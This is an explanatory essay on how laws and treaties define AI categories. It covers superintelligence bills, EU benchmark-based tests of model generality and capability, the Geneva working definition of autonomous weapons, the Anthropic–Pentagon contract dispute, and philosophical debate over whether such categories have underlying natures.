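This vagueness does little harm in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because no company's duties depend on what counts as superintelligence. The duties fall on developers of "advanced" systems, which the bill defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would only watch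 for superintelligence, so that the department could advise Congress on how to respond, including by possible nationalisation. Officials who reported that a system was approaching superintelligence could explain how they read the definition.

The meaning of the term could affect who goes to prison under the Sanders–Casar bill. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that company decision-makers and others who recklessly violated the law could face up to 20 years. The bill was still in committee when that article was published, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

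Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors did say in their release that current models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research on smarter AI. None of these abilities amounts to exceeding people across most domains, but they are relevant to the other test, whether a system could disempower humanity. Someone who thought that hacking and virus design were enough to do so would have to conclude that the ban already applied. The sponsors and their critics might agree about what the models can do but disagree about whether it is enough to disempower humanity, which would be a disagreement about how a catastrophe could happen.

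President Trump made the word "superintelligence" harder to use, because he seems to have used it to mean AI in general. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations on 22 September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He also said he had directed that government documents use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The next day Casar replied that superintelligence could kill countless people. Their dispute was partly verbal, because Casar meant systems too powerful for humans to control. They would still disagree without the word, because the bill Casar unveiled with Sanders would pause advanced AI development and Trump opposes slowing it.

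### Measuring generality

Phrases like "most domains" and "a wide range of distinct tasks" can't be applied without some list of domains. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed one for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, to measure whether a model is general enough to count as general-purpose under the AI Act. They started with a list of 14 abilities drawn from psychologists' work on human intelligence and chose four as most relevant: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

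Their method uses a set of more than 16,000 questions called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). It works in four steps:

1. A language model, following written rubrics, rates how much of each ability every question demands. A question might need little attention but a lot of logic.
2. The model under test answers the questions.
3. For each ability and each level of demand, evaluators work out how often the model succeeds. They leave out questions that demand more of some other ability, so that a model doesn't get a low mark for comprehension because the logic was too hard.
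4. The model's level for that ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

These levels help predict whether a model will answer new questions correctly. Given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, a program that uses the ratings can usually identify which is which at least 85% of the time.

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 15 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.30 across the abilities, Llama 3.1 405B 3.73, GPT-4o 3.90 and OpenAI's o1 5.33. The averaging method barely affected the results, but the choice of threshold affected them a lot. Eight of the 15 models would count as general-purpose with a threshold of 3.5, and only o1 would with a threshold of 4.5.

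The researchers left the choice of threshold to regulators but thought that 4.0 matched what users and experts would intuitively call general-purpose. They gave GPT-4o as an example, though it scored just below 4.0 in their own results. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 4.13 and would qualify. Llama 3.1 405B would not. Since only general-purpose models can belong to the systemic-risk class, Meta would avoid both sets of duties for it. That would be odd, because people use the model for almost everything a chatbot can do.

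The choice of list matters even more for superintelligence. On the short list, a system that exceeds people in three of the four abilities exceeds them in most domains. The full list has 14 abilities, including navigation and physical interaction with the world, so the system would need to exceed people in eight. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could agree on every test result and still argue about which list the law meant. Their dispute would be verbal in the broad sense, but not merely verbal, since a prison sentence could depend on it.

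Burden and colleagues also suggest a way to specify which humans a system is compared with. They would adjust the scale so that level 3 meant a task about one person in 1,000 could do, level 4 one in 10,000, and so on. A legislature could then ban systems above a set level in a list of abilities. Confirming a level-5 task directly would mean testing around 100,000 people, so the researchers would extrapolate from easier tasks and recruit specialists for the hardest ones. The results would depend on which population they sampled, so legislators would still have to choose one.

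### A score for the most advanced models

In a second study for the same centre, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) collected results for 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions on many subjects, GPQA-diamond has hard questions that can take an expert over half an hour, MATH level 5 has difficult mathematics problems, and HumanEval has programming tasks.

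To combine the results they used *principal component analysis*, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differ most. This one sum accounted for 69% of the variation. With each benchmark result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it is

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.732, 0.359, 0.452 and 0.829 on the four tests, for a combined score of about 0.51, or 0.52 with unrounded weights. The researchers then chose GPT-4o as the reference model and used its score of 0.99 as the threshold. Nine of the 33 models reached it.

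| Model | Training compute | Generality level (Burden and colleagues) | Score (Hobbhahn and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Not published | 4.44 | 2.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Not tested | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 3.90 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.73 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | Not tested | −2.66 |

This test gives the opposite result to the European presumption for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Llama was trained with more than 10^25 operations but scores below GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained with fewer but scores above GPT-4o. Meta could use a result like this as evidence to rebut the presumption, and the Commission could use it to designate DeepSeek-V3.

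The ranking was fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues left out MMLU-Pro, only 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models changed order, and leaving out any other single benchmark had a similar effect. But small differences in scores can still decide close cases. Mistral Large, at 0.94, would have passed GPT-4o's mark with two more percentage points on GPQA.

To save money, the researchers would test in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be excluded, as would any that then did badly on GPQA or MATH. Only the remaining models would take the expensive tests, in which they work as agents on software and machine-learning tasks.

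### Problems with testing

Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within a percentage point of full marks, and they thought HumanEval might no longer separate leading models by May 2025. A model that answered every question correctly on all four tests would score 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 3.11 early that year. Once several models are near the maximum, the score no longer distinguishes the most advanced from the very good. The researchers would replace saturated benchmarks every six months. This would keep the test useful, but it would also change the weights, so regulators would have to retest old models to compare them with new ones. ADeLe has an advantage here because evaluators can add harder questions without changing the scale.

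A model may also score poorly because of how the test is run. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom of the 33 models, far below DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. It repeatedly reached the token limit on its responses before giving an answer. With a score of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, R1 would have been excluded at the first step by a regulator applying the staged test unchanged. Yet in the other study, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 4.40, well above GPT-4o.

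A model with a calculator or web search can also do things it can't do alone, so Burden and colleagues want regulators to specify the tools in advance and give every model the same ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues would prescribe the number of runs and the style of prompt, and would give models a command line, a Python tool and an editor for agent tasks. They don't ask for the best possible tools, since the test only has to rank models against one another. That is reasonable for the EU's comparison with "the most advanced" models, but it wouldn't be enough for a test of dangerous abilities, because a criminal would use the best tools available.

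Companies might also score badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because customers read the same benchmarks. The researchers would also let a regulator's higher result override the company's if both had used the same methods. Reputation is a weaker deterrent if a company can publish a result obtained with careful prompting and send the regulator a lower one. Detailed instructions limit this for question-and-answer tests, but the researchers admit that agent tests leave more room for it.

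Timing is a harder problem, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The delay matters little if a law requires a safety report on a finished model, but if a law bans developing a system, the developer may have broken the law before anyone can run the test. The Sanders–Casar bill's reference to recklessness would help, since a court could ask what the developer had reason to expect. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 also relied on reasonable expectations, and the Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark results from companies that haven't finished training. But Hobbhahn and colleagues describe predicting a model's abilities from scaling laws as "still elusive". Legislators who want early warning will probably still need a compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models during training.

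The European definition looks circular. A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, but regulators can't apply this until they know which models those are. Read strictly, "the most advanced models" would cover only the single best model and any that tied with it, which can't be what the legislators intended. If it refers to a group, someone has to decide where the group ends. Hobbhahn and colleagues would set the threshold between the weakest model in the group and the strongest outside it, which takes the group as given. They leave the regulator to choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds. This removes the circularity, but the regulator then decides where to draw the line, and the statistics only rank the models. Nine of the 33 models would have qualified with GPT-4o as the reference model, compared with two if it had been o1-preview.

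The researchers chose GPT-4o as the reference model only for illustration, and by July 2025 they thought o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. As the reference model improves, older models leave the class, though they can do exactly what they could before. This moving standard suits people who want the law to cover only unprecedented abilities. People worried about a particular danger, such as help with making poisons, would do better with a fixed standard like the one in the May 2024 bill.

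## Definitions of autonomous weapons

Definitions of autonomous weapons usually describe how a system acts once activated, so a simple machine can meet them while a very capable one does not. The US Department of Defense issued an influential definition in Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the revised directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator", but the revised directive defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" did not change which systems the definition covers. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a study in international law with references up to August 2026, still cites the 2023 version.

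The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, similarly defines autonomous weapons in its 2021 position paper as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It adds that the person who launches such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or exactly when and where the strike will happen. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general *target profile*, such as the shape and heat of a tank.

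### Selecting, engaging and intervening

Engaging a target means attacking it, and according to Sari no participant in the international talks on these weapons has proposed another meaning. "Select" is harder to define, because armed forces use it for a long process. In NATO's procedure, political leaders decide which kinds of target to consider, and analysts then identify candidates. Officers check that each one is lawful to attack and rank those that pass. Before firing, the crew confirms that the target in front of them is the one on the list. If "select" meant all of this, no weapon in use would be autonomous, because not even a headquarters has automated the whole process.

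Sari thinks the realistic case is a weapon that finds members of a category people chose beforehand. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a *loitering munition*, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into. Its crew launches it into a chosen area, where it looks for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without human approval. A crew can also fire a radar-homing missile at one particular radar. The crew has then selected the target, and the missile only improves its own aim. But if the crew let the missile attack any radar of a certain type in a wide area, the missile would select its own target, as the Harpy does.

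"Without human intervention" has to mean that nobody intervenes between activation and attack, because people still perform tasks before launch. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* lists some of these, such as choosing the category of target, building the profile and deciding how close a match must be. Sari and the Lieber Institute's article both conclude that asking which of these tasks people perform is more useful than arguing about the verbs in the definition.

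The phrase also excludes software that only recommends targets. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data and suggests targets to analysts. It isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person decides whether to act on each suggestion. Sari notes that in some cases the operator only confirms what the software proposes. An officer who approved a hundred suggestions in an hour would still have intervened a hundred times, so every definition that depends on human intervention would exclude the system.

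### Definitions that require more than acting alone

Britain used to define autonomy much more narrowly. The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight. Britain applied the same idea in the talks in 2018, when, according to Sari, it suggested that the Phalanx, a ship's automatic gun for shooting down missiles, can detect a target that fits its settings but cannot detect and select one by its own reasoning.

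China submitted a list of five features to the same talks in April 2018. A lethal autonomous weapon system would have to

- carry enough explosive or other payload to kill;
- operate without human intervention or control during its whole task;
- be impossible to stop once started;
- kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- learn from its surroundings and extend its abilities beyond what people expected.

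A weapon needs all five, so adding a working off switch is enough to take it out of the category.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared official definitions from states and international organisations in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They found that the definitions emphasise different aspects of the weapons, and argued that this makes it harder to agree on whether and how to use them. They named four aspects as essential: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. Their own definition is meant to be neutral about whether the weapons are acceptable. It covers systems that can identify, select or attack a target without another agent's intervention, whether or not they are under human control. They treat lethal systems, whose purpose is to use force against people, as a subset.

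This is a clear improvement on the Chinese list, which makes lack of control part of the definition. Under that list, a rule that "lethal autonomous weapons must remain under human control" would make no sense, because a weapon under human control would not count as a lethal autonomous weapon. A drawback of Taddeo and Blanchard's "or" is that, read literally, it covers a missile that homes in on a target its crew selected, since the missile carries out the attack by itself.

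Michael Horowitz's *Why Words Matter* (2016) distinguishes autonomy in a munition, in a platform such as a ship or vehicle, and in a system that plans military operations. Horowitz, a political scientist who later led the Pentagon office responsible for revising its directive on autonomous weapons, warned that states that don't say which they mean can't judge a proposal to regulate "autonomous weapons", because they can't tell whether it would affect missiles they already own or a computer that replaces a general.

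### The wording agreed in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts landmines, blinding lasers and some other weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The group's rules let any state block a decision.

An early draft from November 2024 covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required a system to do all three. A weapon that chose among vehicles a person had already identified would have met the earlier definition but might not meet the later one. The June 2026 draft, which Sari quotes, kept all three requirements and covered only weapons that meet them without intervention by the operator.

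Under the December draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. Without that clause, a state could have argued that its Harpies were not autonomous because people had written the list of radar signals. In March 2026 the drafters added an exclusion for cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

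The exclusion caused one of the last arguments. In the final session, Ireland called it a loophole, according to a machine transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Ireland argued that the longer a weapon searches and the further it travels, the less reliable an operator's earlier judgement about the target becomes. Brazil had proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and several delegations supported the proposal.

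Delegates also disagreed about word order. The chair wanted to write "specific group of targets", while Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama preferred "group of specific targets". If an officer designates a convoy of twelve vehicles and a drone picks which of them to hit, the officer has determined a specific group but has not necessarily judged each vehicle to be a target, and one may be an ambulance. Bangladesh wanted a human to have determined every target.

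The chair kept the original order and explained it. According to another United Nations machine transcript, he put on record in the closing session that a "specific group" means one the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation. A category within which the system works out what to attack does not count, so the definition still covers the Harpy. The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. The group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose, which would have let a manufacturer argue that a gun built to shoot down missiles was not meant to kill anyone.

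These two rulings can conflict when a drone is capable of finding its own targets but its operator sends it against one chosen vehicle. The drone is covered if its capability decides the matter, but not if the operator's choice does. The chair told delegates to read the sentences together, but that leaves open which one prevails.

The word "lethal" was also the subject of a long-running dispute. Some participants objected that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a property of the weapon, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The December draft kept the word but added that a system still counts if someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects. In the final week, South Korea asked for "with lethal force" in the opening sentence, and New Zealand replied that this could narrow the definition too much. Including "lethal" would greatly change which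 weapons the definition covers if the word meant designed to kill, but would hardly change this if it meant able to kill, because a weapon that can destroy a radar can usually kill its crew.

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, complained that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The agreed definition is a non-binding working definition.

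### Five cases

Much of the disagreement about these definitions concerns weapons that already exist. The Phalanx has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. During an engagement it searches for and detects targets, assesses the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it hit, all without operator input. Sea mines are an older idea, but some modern ones are also selective and explode only when the sound or magnetic field of a passing ship matches their settings.

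The drones in the last two rows of the table have both lost their radio link, as often happens when an enemy jams it. One continues towards a vehicle its operator had already chosen, while the other has instructions to look for any tank in the area.

| Weapon | US directive (2023) | Red Cross (2021) | Britain (2017) | China (2018) | Geneva wording (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine set for certain ships | Exempt | In | Out | Out | Unclear |
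| Phalanx in automatic mode | In | In | Out | Out | In |
| Harpy | In | In | Out | Out | In |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a chosen vehicle | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out, if it can't choose another target |
| Drone that goes on to look for any tank | In | In | Out | Out | In |

Sea mines fit the Red Cross's wording well, because the sailors who lay them don't know which ship will set them off or when. Directive 3000.09 exempts mines regardless of their capabilities. The Geneva talks have generally treated mines as outside the subject, partly because, in Sari's words, such devices typically "apply no discriminating criteria". That is true of a mine that explodes when anyone steps on it, but a mine that compares a ship's sound with a stored pattern is doing roughly what the Harpy does with radar signals. The United States said landmines could also be set aside because a protocol to the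 convention already covers them, but that protocol doesn't apply to anti-ship mines at sea.

Under the American directive, a drone that loses its radio link and finishes its attack is still *semi-autonomous*, because it engages only a target that an operator selected. No one can call off the attack after the link is lost, but the same is true of an artillery shell once it is fired.

### A ban that would bind nobody

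The British and Chinese definitions exclude all five weapons. Critics suspect that narrow definitions are meant to do this, since they let a state support a ban on "autonomous weapons" without giving anything up. In April 2018, the month it submitted its list, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. No army wants a weapon that it can't stop and that attacks regardless of the target, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. Britain said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any, but under its definition nobody else had any either. In 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI criticised the British definition for differing from those of other governments and recommended changing it.

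Supporters of a narrow definition reasonably reply that a ban on everything in the American category would include the guns that protect ships from missiles, which no navy would accept. They would therefore reserve the term for weapons that deserve a ban. In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which states would regulate, and it used its five features to describe the unacceptable ones. A ban on weapons that nobody has may also be useful later. The parties to the convention prohibited blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had deployed them.

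Advances in technology are more likely to bring weapons under Britain's definition than China's. The British definition requires a weapon to understand a commander's intent. No machine could do this in 2017, but current language models can turn a general instruction into a plan, so a weapon that used one might meet the test. China's criteria require that a weapon be impossible to shut off, and better technology won't make weapons meet them in the same way, because a manufacturer can always add an off switch.

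Another weakness of the reply is its assumption that whatever a definition covers must be banned. Directive 3000.09 covers the Phalanx but allows it, and even exempts weapons that defend crewed ships from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons must pass. Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged delegates to adopt a broad definition and place prohibitions and duties inside it. The Red Cross would do the same, by prohibiting weapons that are unpredictable or that target people and restricting the rest. A state could therefore accept a broad definition and keep its ships' guns, which makes the best argument for a narrow definition much weaker. A state might still fear that other states would widen the prohibitions later.

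### Human control

Much of what a treaty would require depends on a different phrase, *meaningful human control*, which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. It describes how people should use a weapon, while "without human intervention" describes what the weapon does, so both can apply to the same weapon. *Target profiles* (Moyes 2020), an Article 36 paper, describes systems in which sensors gather data, a computer analyses them and the weapon applies force, all inside an "envelope" of time and space without human engagement. People can keep some control over the result by making the envelope small. A Phalanx that runs for ten minutes in an empty sea is under tighter control than a Harpy that circles for hours over a region, though nobody approves the individual attacks of either.

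The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the standard in its directive. The December draft combined the ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, the draft said, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and should be able to deactivate the weapon in time. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, for example through machine learning while in use.

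States can agree on such a phrase and still disagree about how much control it requires. Before the report was adopted, Turkey put on record its view that the text does not require constant, direct control at every phase. Russia told the committee preparing the next conference that human control is important but that each state should decide its form, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the meeting. Austria said at the same meeting that humans "must always remain in control". Both states support what they call human control, but a Harpy crew that met Russia's standard might not meet Austria's.

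### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention met from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and a single objection was enough to stop the proposal.

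*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that on 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

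The mandate says "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. To those delegations, "negotiate" suggested that a treaty would follow, which they were unwilling to promise. The dispute therefore seems more than verbal, even though diplomats who develop a text together will presumably negotiate over it. A similar problem had come up in September. Another United Nations transcript shows the chair deleting a paragraph because some states thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that already existed. Austria noted with regret that the paragraph concerned manufacturing and related issues.

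### The quarrel without the word "autonomous"

The events of 2026 come close to a natural test of Chalmers's method of elimination. In September all the parties accepted one working definition of "autonomous weapon". If they had been disagreeing mainly about what the term meant, the dispute should then have faded, but eleven weeks later they were as divided as ever over whether to negotiate a ban. This suggests that the meaning of the term was never the main obstacle. The evidence is imperfect, because the definition is provisional and some states may have accepted it only because it isn't binding.

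Some of the dispute is still verbal. When Britain suggested in 2018 that the Phalanx gun does not select its targets, it had no evident disagreement with the United States about how the gun works. Without using "autonomous" or "select", both could have agreed that it searches for objects, compares them with settings that people have chosen and fires at those that match. The dispute over whether a sea mine "selects" a ship is probably also verbal. Neither dispute would be merely verbal under a treaty that attached duties to the term "autonomous weapon", because navies would then have to change how they use these weapons.

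Other disagreements would remain even without the word, and several are factual. One is about how quickly an operator's judgement about a target becomes unreliable after launch. Ireland's objection to the exclusion depends on the answer, which probably differs between an empty sea and a city. Another is about whether weapons that choose their own targets would harm more or fewer civilians than soldiers do. Russia says that such weapons can comply better with the laws of war and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Tests and battlefield records could support or undermine its claim about compliance.

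There is also a legal disagreement, which both sides can state without using the word "autonomous". An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. On Sari's reading, the Red Cross suggests that the people using an autonomous weapon must complete this check before launch. Sari argues that they can't, because the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, and nobody knows which one that will be until the weapon has found it. Sari concludes that part of the duty remains to be met after launch.

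The remaining disagreement is about which weapons to prohibit. If trials showed that a machine mistook civilians for soldiers less often than human troops do, that would strengthen Russia's case and weaken any objection based on errors. It would not persuade someone who thinks that no machine should ever choose a person to kill, and the Red Cross gives ethical reasons of this kind for its proposed ban on targeting people. States also disagree about whether to accept binding limits on weapons their rivals might build. A better definition can clarify which weapons these disagreements concern, but it won't resolve them, because they are about values and trust.

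### "Fully autonomous weapons" in a contract

The term "fully autonomous weapons" also caused a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract and accepted its limits on use. In January 2026 a department memorandum ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all contracts within 180 days, according to *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and "fully autonomous weapons".

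On 4 March the department formally notified Anthropic that it considered the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used for firms with ties to rival states, such as Huawei. A federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled in Anthropic's favour (Open Magazine, *THE CLAUDE WAR*, 2026). But in September the company lost its legal fight to remove the label (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

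Anthropic and the Pentagon appeared to agree about autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's description of them could cover very little. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who denied any wish to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Launching any weapon involves a human decision, so a department that used Harpies could make the same denial.

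Anthropic's phrase is also unclear, because Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not "fully autonomous" ones. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026), the company wanted to prevent its tools from controlling autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes a demand that a human remain in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike. A Harpy's crew is in the chain because it chooses the area and the type of target, but it may not exercise adequate oversight afterwards. The apparent agreement between the company and the department could therefore be verbal, since both may reject "autonomous weapons" but mean different things by the term.

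Without the term "autonomous weapon", the department and Anthropic would still disagree about who sets the limits on Claude's use. The department wanted the law to be the only restriction, and its own directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review. Anthropic wanted to add a restriction of its own. Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, thinks that neither of these arrangements nor any other contract can substitute for public rules on military AI.

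There may also have been a factual disagreement about reliability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and a person close to the company called this a judgement about product safety. Parnell's reported statement did not address reliability. The January memorandum addressed it in general terms, directing the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Better models could remove Amodei's stated objection, which rests on what the models can do now, but not the Red Cross's objection to weapons that target people.

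## Whether AI categories have underlying natures

The diplomats in Geneva bargained over their definition as if they could settle it either way. Some philosophers think that a definition can also be true or false. A jeweller who defined gold as any heavy yellow metal would be wrong, even if every customer agreed, because the definition leaves out gold's nature. If "frontier model" or "autonomous weapon" names something with an underlying nature, legislators could be similarly wrong about it. Anyone who thinks planets have such a nature will deny that the dispute over Pluto is verbal.

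### Words for things nobody yet understands

In 1690 the English philosopher John Locke distinguished two senses of "essence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence* defines a substance's *real essence* as the unknown constitution that causes its observable qualities. A *nominal essence* is the idea by which people define a sort of thing, such as "heavy, yellow and malleable" for gold. Locke held that people sort things by nominal essences, and called the sorting "the workmanship of the understanding". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), one reason was that Locke expected gaps between genuine species but saw only smooth gradations. Scholars still disagree about how far he took this view. *The Univocity of Real Essence in Locke* argues that, for Locke, real essences do make a classification right or wrong, and that he denied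 only that our ordinary words follow them.

Hilary Putnam thought that some ordinary words name things with an underlying nature. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), he imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the rain and oceans consist of a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same there, and would correct themselves once they analysed the liquid. On this view, "water" referred to H2O even before anyone knew any chemistry, because people used the word for whatever stuff filled their lakes. Sometimes a word turns out to cover two substances, as "jade" covers two distinct minerals.

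Species have no defining formula, and their members vary. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, therefore proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. In a sexually reproducing species, interbreeding spreads genes through the population, so the animals keep sharing most of their features. An animal can lack one of these features and still belong to the species, and a population that is splitting in two may not clearly belong to either species. But people didn't invent the cluster, and biologists have to find out which properties belong to it and which mechanisms keep them together.

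Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, applied such ideas to statutes. *Legal Realism and Functional Kinds* (Spaak, 2021) quotes his claim that "death" refers to a natural kind of event, "whatever its true nature might turn out to be". Doctors used to consider people dead once their heart and lungs had stopped, but can now revive some of them. Moore would say that the word has kept its meaning and doctors have learned more about what it names.

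Bix explains in *Michael Moore's Realist Approach to Law* that Moore thinks a judge may ignore a statutory definition that "runs counter to the true nature of the thing" the legislators had in mind. Suppose a statute lets surgeons take organs from the dead and defines death as the stopping of the heart and lungs. Moore thinks a judge should not let surgeons operate on someone they could still revive. He also gives the example of a statute that defines a bird as a two-legged animal covered with feathers. Read literally, this definition covers a horse with a feather pillow on its back, since a horse has at least two legs.

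### Whale oil in New York

A New York jury considered a question of this kind in December 1818. To protect the public from contaminated oil, the state required inspectors to check and brand all fish oil and set a penalty of $25 for each uninspected barrel. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Samuel Judd had bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil. An inspector, James Maurice, sued for the penalty, and Judd answered that whale oil was not fish oil.

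Maurice's lawyers brought evidence, including scripture, that people commonly counted whale oil as fish oil. Judd's side called Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and chemistry, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man" and that only politicians and lawyers still pretended otherwise. After fifteen minutes the jury found for Maurice. Judd asked for a new trial, but the judge put off the decision because the legislature was considering a new bill. The new law limited inspection to fish liver oil. The judge inferred that the old law had covered whale oil, and refused a new trial.

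Burnett (2009), a history of the case, sets it in the century between Linnaeus and Darwin, when naturalists were changing their minds about the order of nature. But the statute's purpose was a better guide for the court than zoology. Contaminated whale oil would cheat a buyer as badly as contaminated cod oil, even though whales have lungs. Both sides agreed about what was in the barrels, so their dispute was verbal, although $75 depended on the outcome.

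Following nature would also have been harder than Mitchill suggested, because fish may have no true nature for a judge to apply. Biologists no longer regard reptiles as a natural kind, and "fish" has the same problem, since a lungfish is more closely related to a human than to a shark.

### Whether capability jumps near a threshold

Some numerical thresholds mark a boundary in nature. A chain reaction dies out in a lump of uranium-235 below the critical mass and grows in one above it. A legal limit set at the critical mass would reflect a fact about uranium. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations would also mark natural boundaries if models changed abruptly near them.

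Some AI researchers called jumps like GPT-3's in arithmetic "emergent abilities", and in 2022 and 2023 they argued with critics over whether all-or-nothing marking produced them. It could if, for example, a problem has ten steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. A steady rise in accuracy on each step can then produce a sharp rise in the test score.

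| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model's test score barely changes as its success rate on single steps rises from 50% to 70%, but it increases more than fivefold as that rate rises from 80% to 95%.

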